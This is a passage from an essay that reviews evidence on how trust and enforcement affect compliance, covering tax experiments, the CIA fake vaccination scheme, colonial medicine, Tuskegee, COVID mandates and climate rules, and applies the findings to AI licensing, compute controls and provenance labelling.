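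These experiments measured what people did, which the Varosia study could not, but each changed only a letter from the tax office. If Nagin and Telep are right that people form their view of an authority over a lifetime, no letter could raise trust by anything close to the difference in trust between two versions of Varosia. Weak results from fairer letters are therefore little evidence about whether trust matters, though they do suggest that a tax office can't easily create it.

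### Punishment among strangers

Researchers also use laboratory games, played for real money, to test whether punishment depends on trust. In the usual version, four players each receive 10 units and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally. A player who contributes one unit gets back 1.5/4 = 0.375 of a unit and so loses 0.625, while each of the others gains 0.375. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing less. In the punishment version, players can see what the others gave and can pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from another player.

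*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 studies of this game, with 7,361 participants in 18 countries, to test two opposite expectations. Punishment might matter most where trust is low, because people there will not contribute without it, or where trust is high, because people there agree that everyone should contribute and accept punishment of those who don't.

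The chance to punish raised contributions more in high-trust societies, even after the researchers controlled for national wealth and democracy. The average increase was 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for studies with weak results that may have gone unpublished. The effect was large in the Netherlands (1.76) and close to zero in Russia (0.03) and Greece (−0.16). In some societies players punish people who gave generously, which may explain why punishment there fails to increase contributions.

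This seems to partly contradict the Varosia study, where trust and power together raised intended compliance by less than the sum of their separate effects. But the study also measured voluntary compliance and evasion, and on both, power had a more favorable effect where trust was high, as in the games. Balliet and Van Lange measured how many people in a country trust others in general, which can be high even where people distrust the tax authority. And the players in the games punished one another, with no government involved.

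The comparison between countries is also fragile. Twelve of the 18 countries supplied only one result each, and Saudi Arabia had one of the highest trust scores although punishment did not work there. Countries also differ in much besides trust. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, by Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, lists the rule of law and religion among the other explanations researchers have proposed for differences in cooperation between strangers.

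### A powerful AI regulator with little trust

The Varosia results suggest that giving an AI regulator inspectors, heavy fines and the power to revoke licences would increase compliance even if most people did not trust it. Authorities with neither trust nor power had the lowest intended compliance and the highest evasion, so low trust is a poor reason to deny a regulator these powers.

However, the regulator would mostly get enforced compliance, which depends on its ability to detect breaches. This is a particular problem for rules on labelling AI content, because breaches are as hard to detect as unrecorded cash payments. Even in a scenario set in an imaginary country, the authorities' power did little to reduce that kind of cheating when people didn't trust them.

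Crowding out may matter less for a developer, which probably has little goodwill to lose, than for its employees and the millions of people who would have to label what they post. A harsh regulator could therefore make developers comply but lose the help of the employees who know most about what those developers are doing. None of these experiments tested employees of regulated companies, so this is an extrapolation.

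The regulator can learn only a little from this evidence about how to win trust. Clear instructions take little effort and seem to work. Courtesy is worthwhile in itself, as Nagin and Telep also say, but nobody has shown that it would change a sceptical public's mind. Limiting what the regulator enforces may do more. Thacher describes how American agents who collected liquor taxes in the late nineteenth century could find hardly anyone willing to inform, testify or serve on a jury. They eventually gained cooperation by concentrating on people who knowingly broke the law, granting clemency widely and seizing less property. This is a single historical case rather than an experiment, but the agents had legal power and little local help, as a distrusted AI regulator would.

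Which cases a regulator pursues first may matter just as much. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* finds that when people morally approve of an act that an authority punishes, they see the authority as less legitimate and become less willing to obey the law. A regulator whose first target was a popular developer of free open-weight models could lose support well beyond that case. Starting with a company that had lied to inspectors about a dangerous model would probably be safer, since hardly anyone would side with the company.

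## Natural experiments on betrayals of trust

Governments have sometimes betrayed people's trust, and the betrayal, or the news of it, has affected some groups much more than others. Researchers can compare those groups in a natural experiment to test whether distrust causes refusal. It would be unethical to test this by having doctors betray randomly chosen patients. Economists have used natural experiments to study three medical betrayals, in Pakistan, Central Africa and the United States.

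### A fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who sent out health workers with hepatitis B vaccine, first to a poor neighbourhood and then to the suburb around the compound. The workers did not know the real purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme in July.

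Islamist groups had long claimed that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, especially girls. The Pakistani Taliban could now point to a real conspiracy. They accused vaccinators of spying for the CIA, and a religious edict in June 2012 cited Afridi as proof.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured the effect by comparing children born at different times in different districts. Most children who get the polio vaccine have their first dose within three months of birth, so parents of a child born in 2010 had usually decided before the news broke, while parents of a child born in late 2011 decided afterward. The districts differed in support for a coalition of Islamist parties at the 2008 election, which served as a measure of sympathy with the Taliban.

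Suppose vaccination fell from 50% to 48% in districts with little Islamist support and from 50% to 37% in districts with a lot. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 13 − 2 = 11 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected all districts equally, such as a national vaccine shortage, and of permanent differences between districts, such as remoteness.

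Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% of the average rate in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. For polio, the fall was roughly 11 percentage points from an average of 42%, which is low partly because the researchers counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. These figures do not describe Pakistan as a whole, and the method would miss a fall that was the same in every district.

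Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann inferred distrust by testing other explanations, rather than measuring parents' trust before and after the news. Vaccination drives did not become less frequent in the more Islamist districts, and the campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, when the last children in the main sample were being born. Fear of reprisals is also an unlikely explanation, since accounting for violence involving the Taliban left the estimates unchanged. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to consult a formal doctor about a sick child. The most persuasive detail is that vaccination against polio and against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell by about three points more for girls than for boys. Unlike a shortage of vaccinators, a rumour about sterilising girls would produce that difference.

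Propaganda seems to have mattered more than the news itself. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings for news. If the facts alone had put parents off, it should have fallen most where people followed Pakistan's main newspapers and television channels, which covered the CIA scheme well. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates looked similar before and after the revelation. The data on news sources came from a 2013 survey, taken after the revelation, so the scandal may have changed where people got their news.

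### Forced treatment in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors led teams through villages in Cameroon and four neighbouring territories to fight sleeping sickness, a fatal disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations, including spinal taps. For years they injected patients with atoxyl, an arsenic-based drug that partially or totally blinded up to a fifth of them. They later injected whole villages with another drug, Lomidine, to prevent the disease, but it did not work and sometimes caused gangrene or death. In 1974 a doctor who had taken part called the Lomidine injections pointless and dangerous.

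Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used French military archives to count how many years colonial medical teams had visited each area, and compared this with health surveys from 1994 to 2014. Children under five had received an average of 53% of nine standard vaccinations. The share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas with 15 years of visits, which the paper gives as the average, than in areas with none. The refusal rate for a free finger-prick blood test for anaemia or HIV, only 4.8% overall, was 5.4 points higher in areas with 15 years of visits than in areas with none.

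The teams might have visited places that already differed from the rest. To account for this, Lowes and Montero used differences in how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. People soak cassava in water to prepare it, which exposes them to tsetse flies, so the teams visited cassava-growing areas more often. When the researchers used only the differences in visits that soil could predict, the estimates rose to 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refused blood tests. The vaccination estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, but the blood-test estimate is firmer.

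A comparison within Cameroon makes it much harder to explain the result by other effects of cassava soil, such as those on farming or diet. Part of the country was under British rule and had no such campaigns. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, cassava soil was associated with fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but with neither on the British side.

Most people in the surveys had never met a French medical team. In Cameroon, people were more likely to refuse a blood test if the teams had often visited their ethnic group or other groups nearby. Distrust therefore probably passes from parents to children and perhaps between neighbours. The Eton, an ethnic group in Cameroon, still have a song about how much the injections hurt.

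### The Tuskegee disclosure

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. It let them believe they were receiving treatment and withheld penicillin, which had become the standard cure by the mid-1940s. The press exposed the study in 1972.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) compared older Black men with white men and with Black women, at different distances from Tuskegee, before and after the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study. After the disclosure, being one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee reduced Black men's outpatient contacts with doctors by 1.29 a year relative to white men and by 0.97 relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between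 Black and white men in 1980.

This result is the most disputed of the three. In *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The New York Times, 2016), the columnist Aaron Carroll doubted that Black men would have lost trust without Black women losing it too. Alsan and Wanamaker explain the difference by arguing that men identified more closely with the victims. Carroll also pointed out that a circle around Tuskegee includes most of the Deep South, where Black men may have had trouble getting care for many other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker had tested this by measuring distance from other places instead, and Tuskegee gave a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them. That is fairly good evidence, but a few places with no syphilis study produced effects at least as large.

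*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reanalysis in *Econ Journal Watch*, rejects the finding. It calls the methods faulty and finds no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's mortality. *Tuskegee Study has Little Effect on Blacks' Willingness to be Study Volunteers* (Baker, 2010) raises a weaker objection. It reports a survey in three cities in which 89% of Black, white and Puerto Rican respondents could not name or identify the study. But this was almost four decades after the disclosure, and the Cameroonian evidence suggests that people can inherit distrust from their parents. They might do so without learning where it came from.

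More recent evidence has the same geographical problem. *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that the racial gap in COVID-19 vaccination closed more slowly in counties nearer Tuskegee, and that vaccination rates were lower near Tuskegee regardless of a county's racial composition. Something about the region other than Black residents' memories must therefore have contributed.

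The 1972 disclosure probably increased distrust, but the estimate of 1.4 years is too uncertain to rely on. How Black patients are treated now may matter at least as much. The historian Susan Reverby, an expert on the Tuskegee study, told The New York Times that people often use its name as a metaphor for structural racism. *Building trust during crises by engaging with existing distrust* describes Susan Moore, a Black doctor who posted a video from hospital in 2020 about having to beg for adequate COVID-19 treatment, and died soon afterwards. That video could lead people to distrust hospitals even if they had never heard of the Tuskegee study.

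### When distrust spreads

These cases suggest that a betrayal must be real, or at least credible, to do lasting damage. All three betrayals were real, so none of the studies can show what a purely invented one would do. Pakistan comes closest to a test of this. The false sterilisation story predated the CIA scheme, yet vaccination in the more Islamist districts had not been declining relative to other districts before July 2011. It fell behind once a true story about spying made the false one easier to believe. An accurate correction about sterilisation would not have addressed the spying.

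Organised groups can make the damage worse, as the Taliban did, but distrust does not depend on them. Nobody needed to campaign against medicine in Central Africa, because so many families had experienced the injections themselves. Very few Pakistani parents had any contact with Afridi's team, and most learned about it from other people. An organised group probably matters most when a betrayal directly affects few people.

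Distrust also tends to stay within one domain. Lowes and Montero found that in Cameroon and Gabon, the two countries with suitable data, past visits by medical teams had no detectable effect on trust in neighbours, police, local government or parliament. World Bank health projects received worse ratings in heavily visited areas, but projects in other sectors did not.

Distrust can still affect a wide domain. In Pakistan, a fake hepatitis B campaign reduced vaccination against polio and measles, and led some parents to consult spiritualists and homeopaths instead of doctors. The Central African result may also have a simpler explanation. The colonial government that ordered the injections no longer exists, so people had little reason to blame today's police for them, while a nurse with a needle still resembles the earlier threat. If the same government had remained in power, distrust might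 have spread further.

People in all three studies were largely free to decline what the doctors offered. The studies show that betrayal reduces voluntary cooperation, but they don't measure how many people would refuse if refusal carried a penalty.

### Repairing trust

Much less research deals with how to restore trust. Kalulu and colleagues reviewed 194 studies, of which two concerned repairing trust and one concerned maintaining it. They conclude that it remains uncertain how well particular strategies work.

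In Pakistan, the fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began working with religious leaders and carrying books and videos of religious rulings in favour of vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this outreach may explain the partial recovery, but they had no comparison group of districts without it, so memories of the scandal may have faded instead.

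In January 2013, the deans of twelve American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest the CIA's use of a vaccination programme as cover. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to do this again, but the announcement probably came too late to have started the recovery. Still, in April 2013 even the Taliban offered to leave polio drives alone if nobody used them for spying and the vaccine complied with Islamic law. A believable ban on spying evidently mattered to the programme's most violent opponents, though conflict continued to disrupt vaccination.

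Who delivers the service also seems to matter. Lowes and Montero cite an experiment in which Black men were more likely to accept flu vaccines and blood tests from a Black doctor than from a white one. In the American Economic Association's *The long shadow of colonial medicine* (2021), Lowes recommends finding the right local leaders to support health campaigns. There is less evidence for apologies. *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals* reviewed 14 studies, most of which stressed the importance of acknowledging past abuse. This advice comes largely from interviews and focus groups, and does not show that acknowledgement increases vaccination.

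Competence alone may not be enough either. *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Black Americans' hesitancy had more to do with the government's motives than its competence.

### A comparable betrayal under AI rules

The CIA's scheme did so much damage because it secretly used a programme meant to protect people for another purpose. Several AI rules could allow similar misuse. Officials might pass developers' confidential safety reports to a favoured competitor, or to an intelligence service looking for weaknesses to exploit. Police might use the signed records in a video to identify who filmed a protest. An agency might collect cloud companies' customer lists to enforce compute controls and then search them for journalists' sources. These examples are hypothetical, and the predictions that follow from them are inferences from medicine. None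 of the three studies concerned AI or measured how companies behave.

If the parallel holds, people would first withdraw the cooperation that is hard to compel. Users would strip provenance records from their files, and engineers would stop volunteering information about near misses. A developer could still file every report the law requires, but have lawyers remove anything useful. A proven betrayal would also make weaker claims more believable, such as the suspicion that advanced chips contain hidden tracking functions. Companies and political groups that already opposed the rules would have good reason to publicise it.

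How far the distrust spread would depend on what people grouped together. Pakistani parents grouped different vaccines together. If the public sees labelling, licensing and incident reporting as one "AI safety" programme, the misuse of one could damage trust in all three, especially if a single agency runs them. A developer's late disclosure of an AI incident would be a different kind of betrayal, since it would mainly damage trust in the company.

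Legislators could reduce the risk by banning other uses of safety data before anyone collects it. The drawback is that the ban would have to apply even when another use seemed justified, as it might have in the CIA's search for Osama bin Laden.

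## Vaccine mandates: stated intentions against measured uptake

Parents in Pakistan and villagers in Cameroon could mostly refuse medicine without a penalty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments penalized refusal by barring people without proof of vaccination from restaurants and some jobs. Uptake usually rose when these rules came in, although earlier surveys had suggested that compulsion would turn many willing people against vaccination.

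### Crowding out

*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) describes several ways compulsion can crowd out willing cooperation. People may resist because they dislike being controlled, which psychologists call reactance and economists call control aversion. A penalty can also lead people to treat vaccination as a matter of self-interest and stop asking what a good citizen would do. Some may infer from a mandate that the vaccine is unattractive or that the government does not trust them.

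Compulsion may also make people less influenced by others' example. Seeing a neighbour get vaccinated is weaker evidence that she thinks the vaccine is safe if she needed it to keep her job than if she volunteered. In the inequality used earlier, c ≤ pF + L + k·s, a mandate raises the expected penalty pF but may lower both the felt duty L and the weight k that people give to what others do. Compliance rises only if the higher penalty outweighs any loss from the other two terms.

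### The German panel

Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 2,653 Germans in April and May 2020 and again that October and November, before Germany had an approved vaccine. Each person rated how far they would agree to be vaccinated, from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"), if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if it was mandatory and the government checked compliance. The share who fully agreed under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%. Agreement with voluntary vaccination hardly changed, with about two thirds choosing 3 or 4 in both surveys.

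The 28% and the two thirds are not directly comparable, because the 28% counts only people who chose 4. When 3s and 4s are both counted, agreement under a mandate fell from 56% to 42%. By the autumn, agreement was about 25 percentage points lower with a mandate than without one. This gap is still large, and it grew while daily infections in Germany rose 15-fold, which should have made a mandate easier to accept.

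Trust in public institutions predicted agreement better than anything else Schmelz and Bowles measured, especially under a mandate. People with little trust more often believed that the vaccine would not work and that a mandate would restrict their freedom. Trust seems less useful for explaining why objections to a mandate grew that autumn. When the researchers followed changes in the same person's trust, the estimated effect was less than a third as large as when they compared different people. Average trust also stayed high, so a general loss of trust cannot explain why agreement fell.

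A third survey in May 2021 showed that few people were firmly opposed. In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) found that of the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys, 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time and 16.5% opposed a mandate every time. Careless answers could hide some firm opponents, but even if they caused every apparent change of mind, the true shares would be only 5.9% and 30.1%.

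Three quarters of those who always opposed a mandate had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Most of them evidently objected to compulsion more than to the vaccine. Firm opposition was again associated with low trust in institutions, but hardly at all with characteristics such as gender and education. Schmelz and Bowles acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since people who oppose vaccination may come to distrust the institutions that recommend it.

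### What the question measured

Because people can dislike an injection and still have it, Schmelz and Bowles asked whether respondents agreed with vaccination, in the sense of "being okay with" it, rather than whether they would comply. They wanted to detect lost goodwill and presumed that most Germans would say they would obey a mandate. The 28% is therefore not a forecast of uptake. *Overcoming resistance to COVID-19 vaccination*, a University of Konstanz press statement about the first study, blurred the difference by describing agreement as willingness to get vaccinated under a mandate.

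The answers about voluntary vaccination predicted uptake well. In May 2021, 73% of German adults either favoured voluntary vaccination or had already had two doses. By late July, 73% had received at least one dose, and vaccination then slowed sharply. Germany had no general mandate, so the answers about compulsion could not be tested in the same way.

Other research shows a similar split between attitudes and behaviour. Natalia, Delporte and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, reviewed 45 studies. Studies of intentions to get vaccinated gave mixed results, while studies of actual uptake more consistently found increases. In one survey they cover, 42.2% of unvaccinated workers said they would refuse vaccination even if their job required it, 25.7% were unsure and 32.1% said they would accept. If workers had acted on those answers,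 job mandates would have caused mass resignations.

### Certificates in France, Italy and Germany

In the summer of 2021, France, Italy and Germany began requiring a COVID certificate to enter places such as restaurants and bars. People could get one through vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. To estimate the effect on vaccine uptake, researchers needed a counterfactual, meaning how many people would have got vaccinated without certificates.

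Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes*, built one from a model of how new products spread. With different letters from theirs, to avoid confusion with the earlier inequality, the daily growth in the vaccinated share x is

growth = (a + b·x)(1 − x/M)

Here a is the rate at which people choose vaccination on their own, b is the added effect of seeing others get vaccinated, and M is the largest share that would ever get vaccinated. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as people imitate one another, and levels off as x approaches M. The researchers fitted this curve to the 100 days before each country announced its certificate, then extended it to the end of 2021. They attributed the difference between the curve and actual uptake to the certificates.

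| Country | First dose at announcement | Predicted for end of 2021 | Actual at end of 2021 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 65.2% | 78.2% | 13.0 points (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Italy | 61.6% | 70.4% | 80.1% | 9.7 points (5.4 to 12.3) |
| Germany | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 6.2 points (2.6 to 6.9) |

These estimates depend heavily on M, the fitted ceiling. In France M was 65.8%, so the curve had almost flattened by December, and the model attributes nearly all vaccinations above that level to the certificate. If something else persuaded people to get vaccinated after July, such as the more contagious Delta variant, the model would attribute those vaccinations to the certificate too.

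Oliu-Barton and colleagues therefore tried a second method, synthetic control. They combined countries without certificates into a weighted average whose vaccine uptake had matched France's before July, and did the same for Italy and Germany. Delta should have affected those countries as well. The results agreed with the first method until late September, after which too many countries had adopted certificates for the comparison to work.

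Other researchers' estimates differ in size. Mills and Rüttenauer, who also used synthetic control but over a shorter period, found 12.8 points for France, 6.6 for Italy and 2.5 for Germany, where the true effect could have been zero. Karaivanov and co-authors found the largest effect in Italy, at 12.1 points, compared with 8 for France and 4.7 for Germany. Oliu-Barton and colleagues warn against inferring causality directly from their figures. Still, it seems safe to conclude that certificates raised uptake in France and Italy by at least several points and had a smaller effect in Germany.

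In May 2021, the panel's answers implied that a mandate would have changed few minds among people still opposed or undecided, and would have pushed slightly more of the undecided into opposition than into agreement. Uptake in Germany rose anyway, most clearly from late November, when the country extended the certificates to workplaces. The comparison is rough because the certificate rules were less strict than the mandate in the survey question, since they also accepted a negative test. But many of those who got vaccinated had probably not changed their opinion of compulsion.

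### American nursing homes and cities

*Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage* (McGarry, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) compared nursing homes in 12 American states that required staff vaccination with homes in 26 states that did not. Eight of the 12 states offered no general alternative, while the other four let staff take regular tests instead.

Ten weeks or more after the announcement, coverage had risen 6.9 points more in states whose mandates had no testing option than in states without a mandate, and 3.1 points more in states whose mandates had one. The larger estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.1 to 13.9. The difference was much clearer in Republican-leaning counties, with gains of 14.3 points without the testing option and 4.3 with it. These counties had started with lower coverage, so they had more room to improve, but the result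 still does not fit well with the expectation that a mandate will fail wherever it is unpopular.

Coverage can also rise because unvaccinated staff leave. In states without the testing option, McGarry and colleagues estimated that coverage would have been 88.3% without the mandate; it was 95.2%. If about seven in every 100 workers had left unvaccinated and nobody had replaced them, coverage would have risen by the same amount with no extra vaccinations. In one Philadelphia nursing home that required vaccination, 17 of 246 employees resigned. But homes across the mandate states did not report more staff shortages, so departures probably explain only part of the rise. The homes reported coverage and shortages themselves and had reasons to make both look good.

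City mandates produced weaker results. *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, by Melo, Neilson and Kemboi, found no significant effect on uptake across nine large cities that required proof of vaccination in places such as restaurants, gyms and theatres. The paper points out that people can avoid a city's rule by going to a neighbouring city, which is much easier than crossing a national border.

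New York may be an exception. Natalia and colleagues cite a study that found uptake there 16.9 points higher than in comparable places, but the city had combined its entry rule with cash payments and employer mandates, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Even so, the city dismissed 1,430 of its own workers for refusing vaccination.

Travel to the next town could plausibly explain the weak city results, but big cities may also have had fewer persuadable people left. Mills and Rüttenauer found that certificates had a larger effect in countries where uptake was below average. The nursing homes offer better evidence that an easy alternative to complying weakens a rule. States with the testing option had lower coverage, and so more room for gains, yet they gained less. These states did not choose their rules at random, but a lack of room for gains does not easily explain the pattern.

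### Costs in other voluntary acts

A mandate can secure compliance where it is enforced and still reduce cooperation elsewhere. Rains and Richards (2024) found no effect of state vaccine mandates on first COVID vaccinations, but they found lower uptake of COVID boosters and of flu vaccines for adults and children in American states with mandates than in states that banned vaccine requirements.

Fitzgerald, in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, showed that Rains and Richards's result on boosters and flu vaccines depended on adjusting for each state's COVID vaccination rate, which in effect compared states with equal rates. Suppose two states both reach 70%, one with a mandate and one without. The state that needed a mandate to get there probably has more reluctant residents, who would get fewer flu shots even if the mandate did no harm.

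When Fitzgerald removed that adjustment, all three associations changed from negative to positive. He does not conclude that mandates encourage flu vaccination, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways. Neither version of the analysis is good evidence about the side effects of mandates. The finding on first vaccinations doesn't depend on the disputed adjustment, but Rains and Richards acknowledged having too little data to detect a small effect.

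Data on individuals in Germany, which made measles vaccination compulsory for children in nurseries and schools in 2020, hint more strongly that a mandate may have harmful effects later. In *Trust keeps anger at bay*, Neufeind, Schmid and Schmid-Küpke began with 6,901 people and surveyed them six times over about a year and a half, recruiting more along the way. Anger at the mandate was low, just under 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it did not fade. Parents' approval of the mandate fell from 3.80 to 3.56.

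People who felt more reactance at the start were less likely to report a voluntary vaccination against meningococcal C disease over a year later. Each extra point on the reactance scale roughly halved the odds. But that estimate came from only 122 people. After the researchers removed careless or inconsistent answers, 68 remained, and the true effect could have been close to zero. The surveys began after the mandate did, so people who resented it may have been less keen on vaccines all along, although the result was similar among those with at least moderate confidence in vaccines.

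In *Trust keeps anger at bay*, more trusting people felt less reactance. People whose trust differed by one point on the five-point scale differed in reactance by almost 0.3 points, but when one person's trust rose by a point, that person's reactance fell by only 0.02 to 0.07 points. Schmelz and Bowles found the same pattern. A government that wins back some trust during a dispute over a mandate will probably not reduce the anger much.

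### Childhood mandates and their removal

Childhood vaccine mandates have longer records than COVID rules. Italy made more childhood vaccines compulsory in 2017, and *Childhood Immunization Coverage Before, During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy* reports that measles coverage then rose by 3.4% a year nationally. In Campania, in the south, it rose by 11.1 points. At one Italian teaching hospital, according to *Measles Seroprotection and Catch-Up Vaccination in Medical Students and Other Healthcare Workers*, the share of people screened who were immune to measles rose from 85.7% in 2020 to 91.8% in 2025, as students who had been at school under the new law arrived. The law applied nationwide, so neither study had an Italian comparison group that was not subject to it.

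Mandates do little for families whose main obstacle is access. Measles coverage fell in parts of Italy during the pandemic, although the law had not changed. France also extended its childhood mandates, but *Persistence of major socio-economic inequalities* (Scronias, Fressard and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.1 million children, found that large gaps between social groups remained.

Vaccination rates can fall under a mandate that is easy to opt out of, as they have in the United States. States require vaccines for school, but many let parents claim an exemption on religious or personal grounds. *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage, United States* reports that the share of kindergartners with an exemption rose from 2.5% in 2018–19 to 3.6% in 2024–25, and that more than 90% of exemptions were non-medical. The share reached another record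 in 2025–26 while vaccination rates fell, according to Richardson (2026), in *Vaccination rates for US students entering kindergarten fall as exemptions climb*. Parents who claim these exemptions avoid the vaccine without breaking the rule.

Much less is known about what happens when a government removes a mandate. Gebremariam, Genie and colleagues (2025) planned a study of this in *Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia* because they found little evidence on it. Florida could have provided some evidence. In September 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis and the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, called for an end to all vaccine mandates, but a bill to widen exemptions passed the state Senate and failed in the House (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida proposes dropping 4 vaccines from school entry requirements*).

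The health department then proposed a narrower rule in August 2026. It would drop four vaccine requirements and extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs, according to CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* reports that some Republicans were wary of the issue before the midterm elections. In October the department paused the plan after a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

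Jacksonville Today (2026) found that Florida's requirements had not changed in the year after the announcement, yet exemptions were at their highest in a decade and parents were confused. Florida's data therefore cannot yet show the effect of removing a mandate, though they may show the effect of officials attacking one. Exemptions were also rising nationally, so the announcement may not have caused the increase in Florida.

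### Crowding out in climate policy

Crowding out also occurs outside medicine. For *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026), Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans similar questions about five climate measures and five COVID measures. Of these respondents, 63% agreed to keep their living room at 21°C or below if the government only recommended it, but only 25% agreed if the government enforced the limit. On average, the drop in agreement under enforcement was 52% larger for the climate measures than for the COVID measures.

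The loss was smaller among people who did not feel that a rule restricted their freedom and, for most measures, among those who thought the measure worked. People convinced that masks were effective were more willing to wear them with enforcement than without it. But even people who believed in limits on meat and home heating resented being forced to follow them.

A common defence of penalties is that they reassure willing people that others will contribute too, as Levi's theory of contingent consent implies. Schmelz and Bowles told some respondents that penalties would stop free-riders, and it made virtually no difference. This counts against the defence but doesn't refute the theory, because reading such a sentence in a survey may be much less persuasive than seeing a cheat pay a fine.

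Schmelz and Bowles don't recommend giving up mandates. In their model, a temporary ban on petrol cars in city centres annoys people but gets enough of them to buy electric cars that chargers spread and prices fall. Most drivers then keep their electric cars after the ban ends. If the ban causes too much resentment, though, the government can never lift it. They also suggest, plausibly, that anger at COVID mandates spread into hostility towards doctors, governments and science, though their survey did not measure this.

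### Why people refused less than surveys suggested

The surveys and the uptake records conflict less than they first appear to, because people can resent a rule and still obey it. Once a mandate existed, people who had only disliked the idea had to choose between getting vaccinated and giving up a job or evenings out. Many others had no firm view or had put vaccination off. Students in the Varosia experiment showed a similar pattern. Power without trust slightly lowered their voluntary compliance but raised their intended compliance by much more.

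Fewer people therefore refuse than say they will when someone checks compliance at a fixed point, passing the check gives them something they want, and they can't easily avoid it. The French certificates and the strict nursing-home mandates came close to meeting all three conditions. More people stayed unvaccinated where they had an alternative, such as testing or a school exemption. A small group refused regardless of the consequences.

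Opposition to a mandate may predict behavior better where nobody checks compliance. Opponents might later skip a voluntary vaccine or vote for a candidate who promises repeal. The evidence for these delayed effects is much thinner than the evidence that mandates raise uptake, partly because researchers rarely follow people long enough to see them. A government that counts only compliance with a mandate can therefore overrate it.

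### Which AI rules resemble which mandate

Model licensing most resembles the nursing-home mandate without a testing option. An agency would deal with a few known organisations, and those that refused could lose their market. A developer that calls licensing intolerable at a public hearing may still apply for a licence. Its threat to move work abroad would deserve more attention than a threat to disobey, because moving could let it avoid the licensing requirement. The wording of exceptions would also matter, since letting developers assess themselves could become the equivalent of the testing option, and use of a broad exemption for research models could grow as use of school vaccine exemptions has.

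Compute controls resemble a vaccine certificate when a seller must have a licence before shipping chips. But customers can sometimes rent the same computing power in another country, much as people can avoid a city's vaccine mandate by going to the next town. The extension of the American controls in November 2026 is an attempt to cover those rentals as well.

Provenance rules are hardest to enforce at a checkpoint. A restaurant could turn away anyone without a vaccine certificate because every customer was supposed to have one, but a platform can't reject every photograph without a provenance record, because many genuine photographs have none. Labelling by ordinary users is therefore more like getting a voluntary booster than showing a certificate, and crowding out could reduce compliance more than it would under licensing. If the climate survey is a guide, believing that labels reduce deception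 would make users resent a labelling duty less.

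## Comparisons between high-trust and low-trust countries

COVID mandates lasted only a few years, and people had formed their views of the government long before. Comparing countries shows what happens where distrust has lasted for generations and has had time to shape the laws. It is hard to isolate the effect of distrust this way, because low-trust countries usually differ from high-trust ones in many other ways, including wealth, the honesty of officials and the number of inspectors the government can pay.

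### Distrust and the number of rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010), a comparison of 57 countries, found that people who distrust their government tend to want more of it. Its main measure was interpersonal distrust, the share of people who told the World Values Survey that one needs to be very careful in dealing with others. The law required more steps to open a business in countries where that share was higher. Distrust alone accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps. After controls for income, education and population, the estimates imply roughly 15% more steps for every 10 percentage points of extra distrust.

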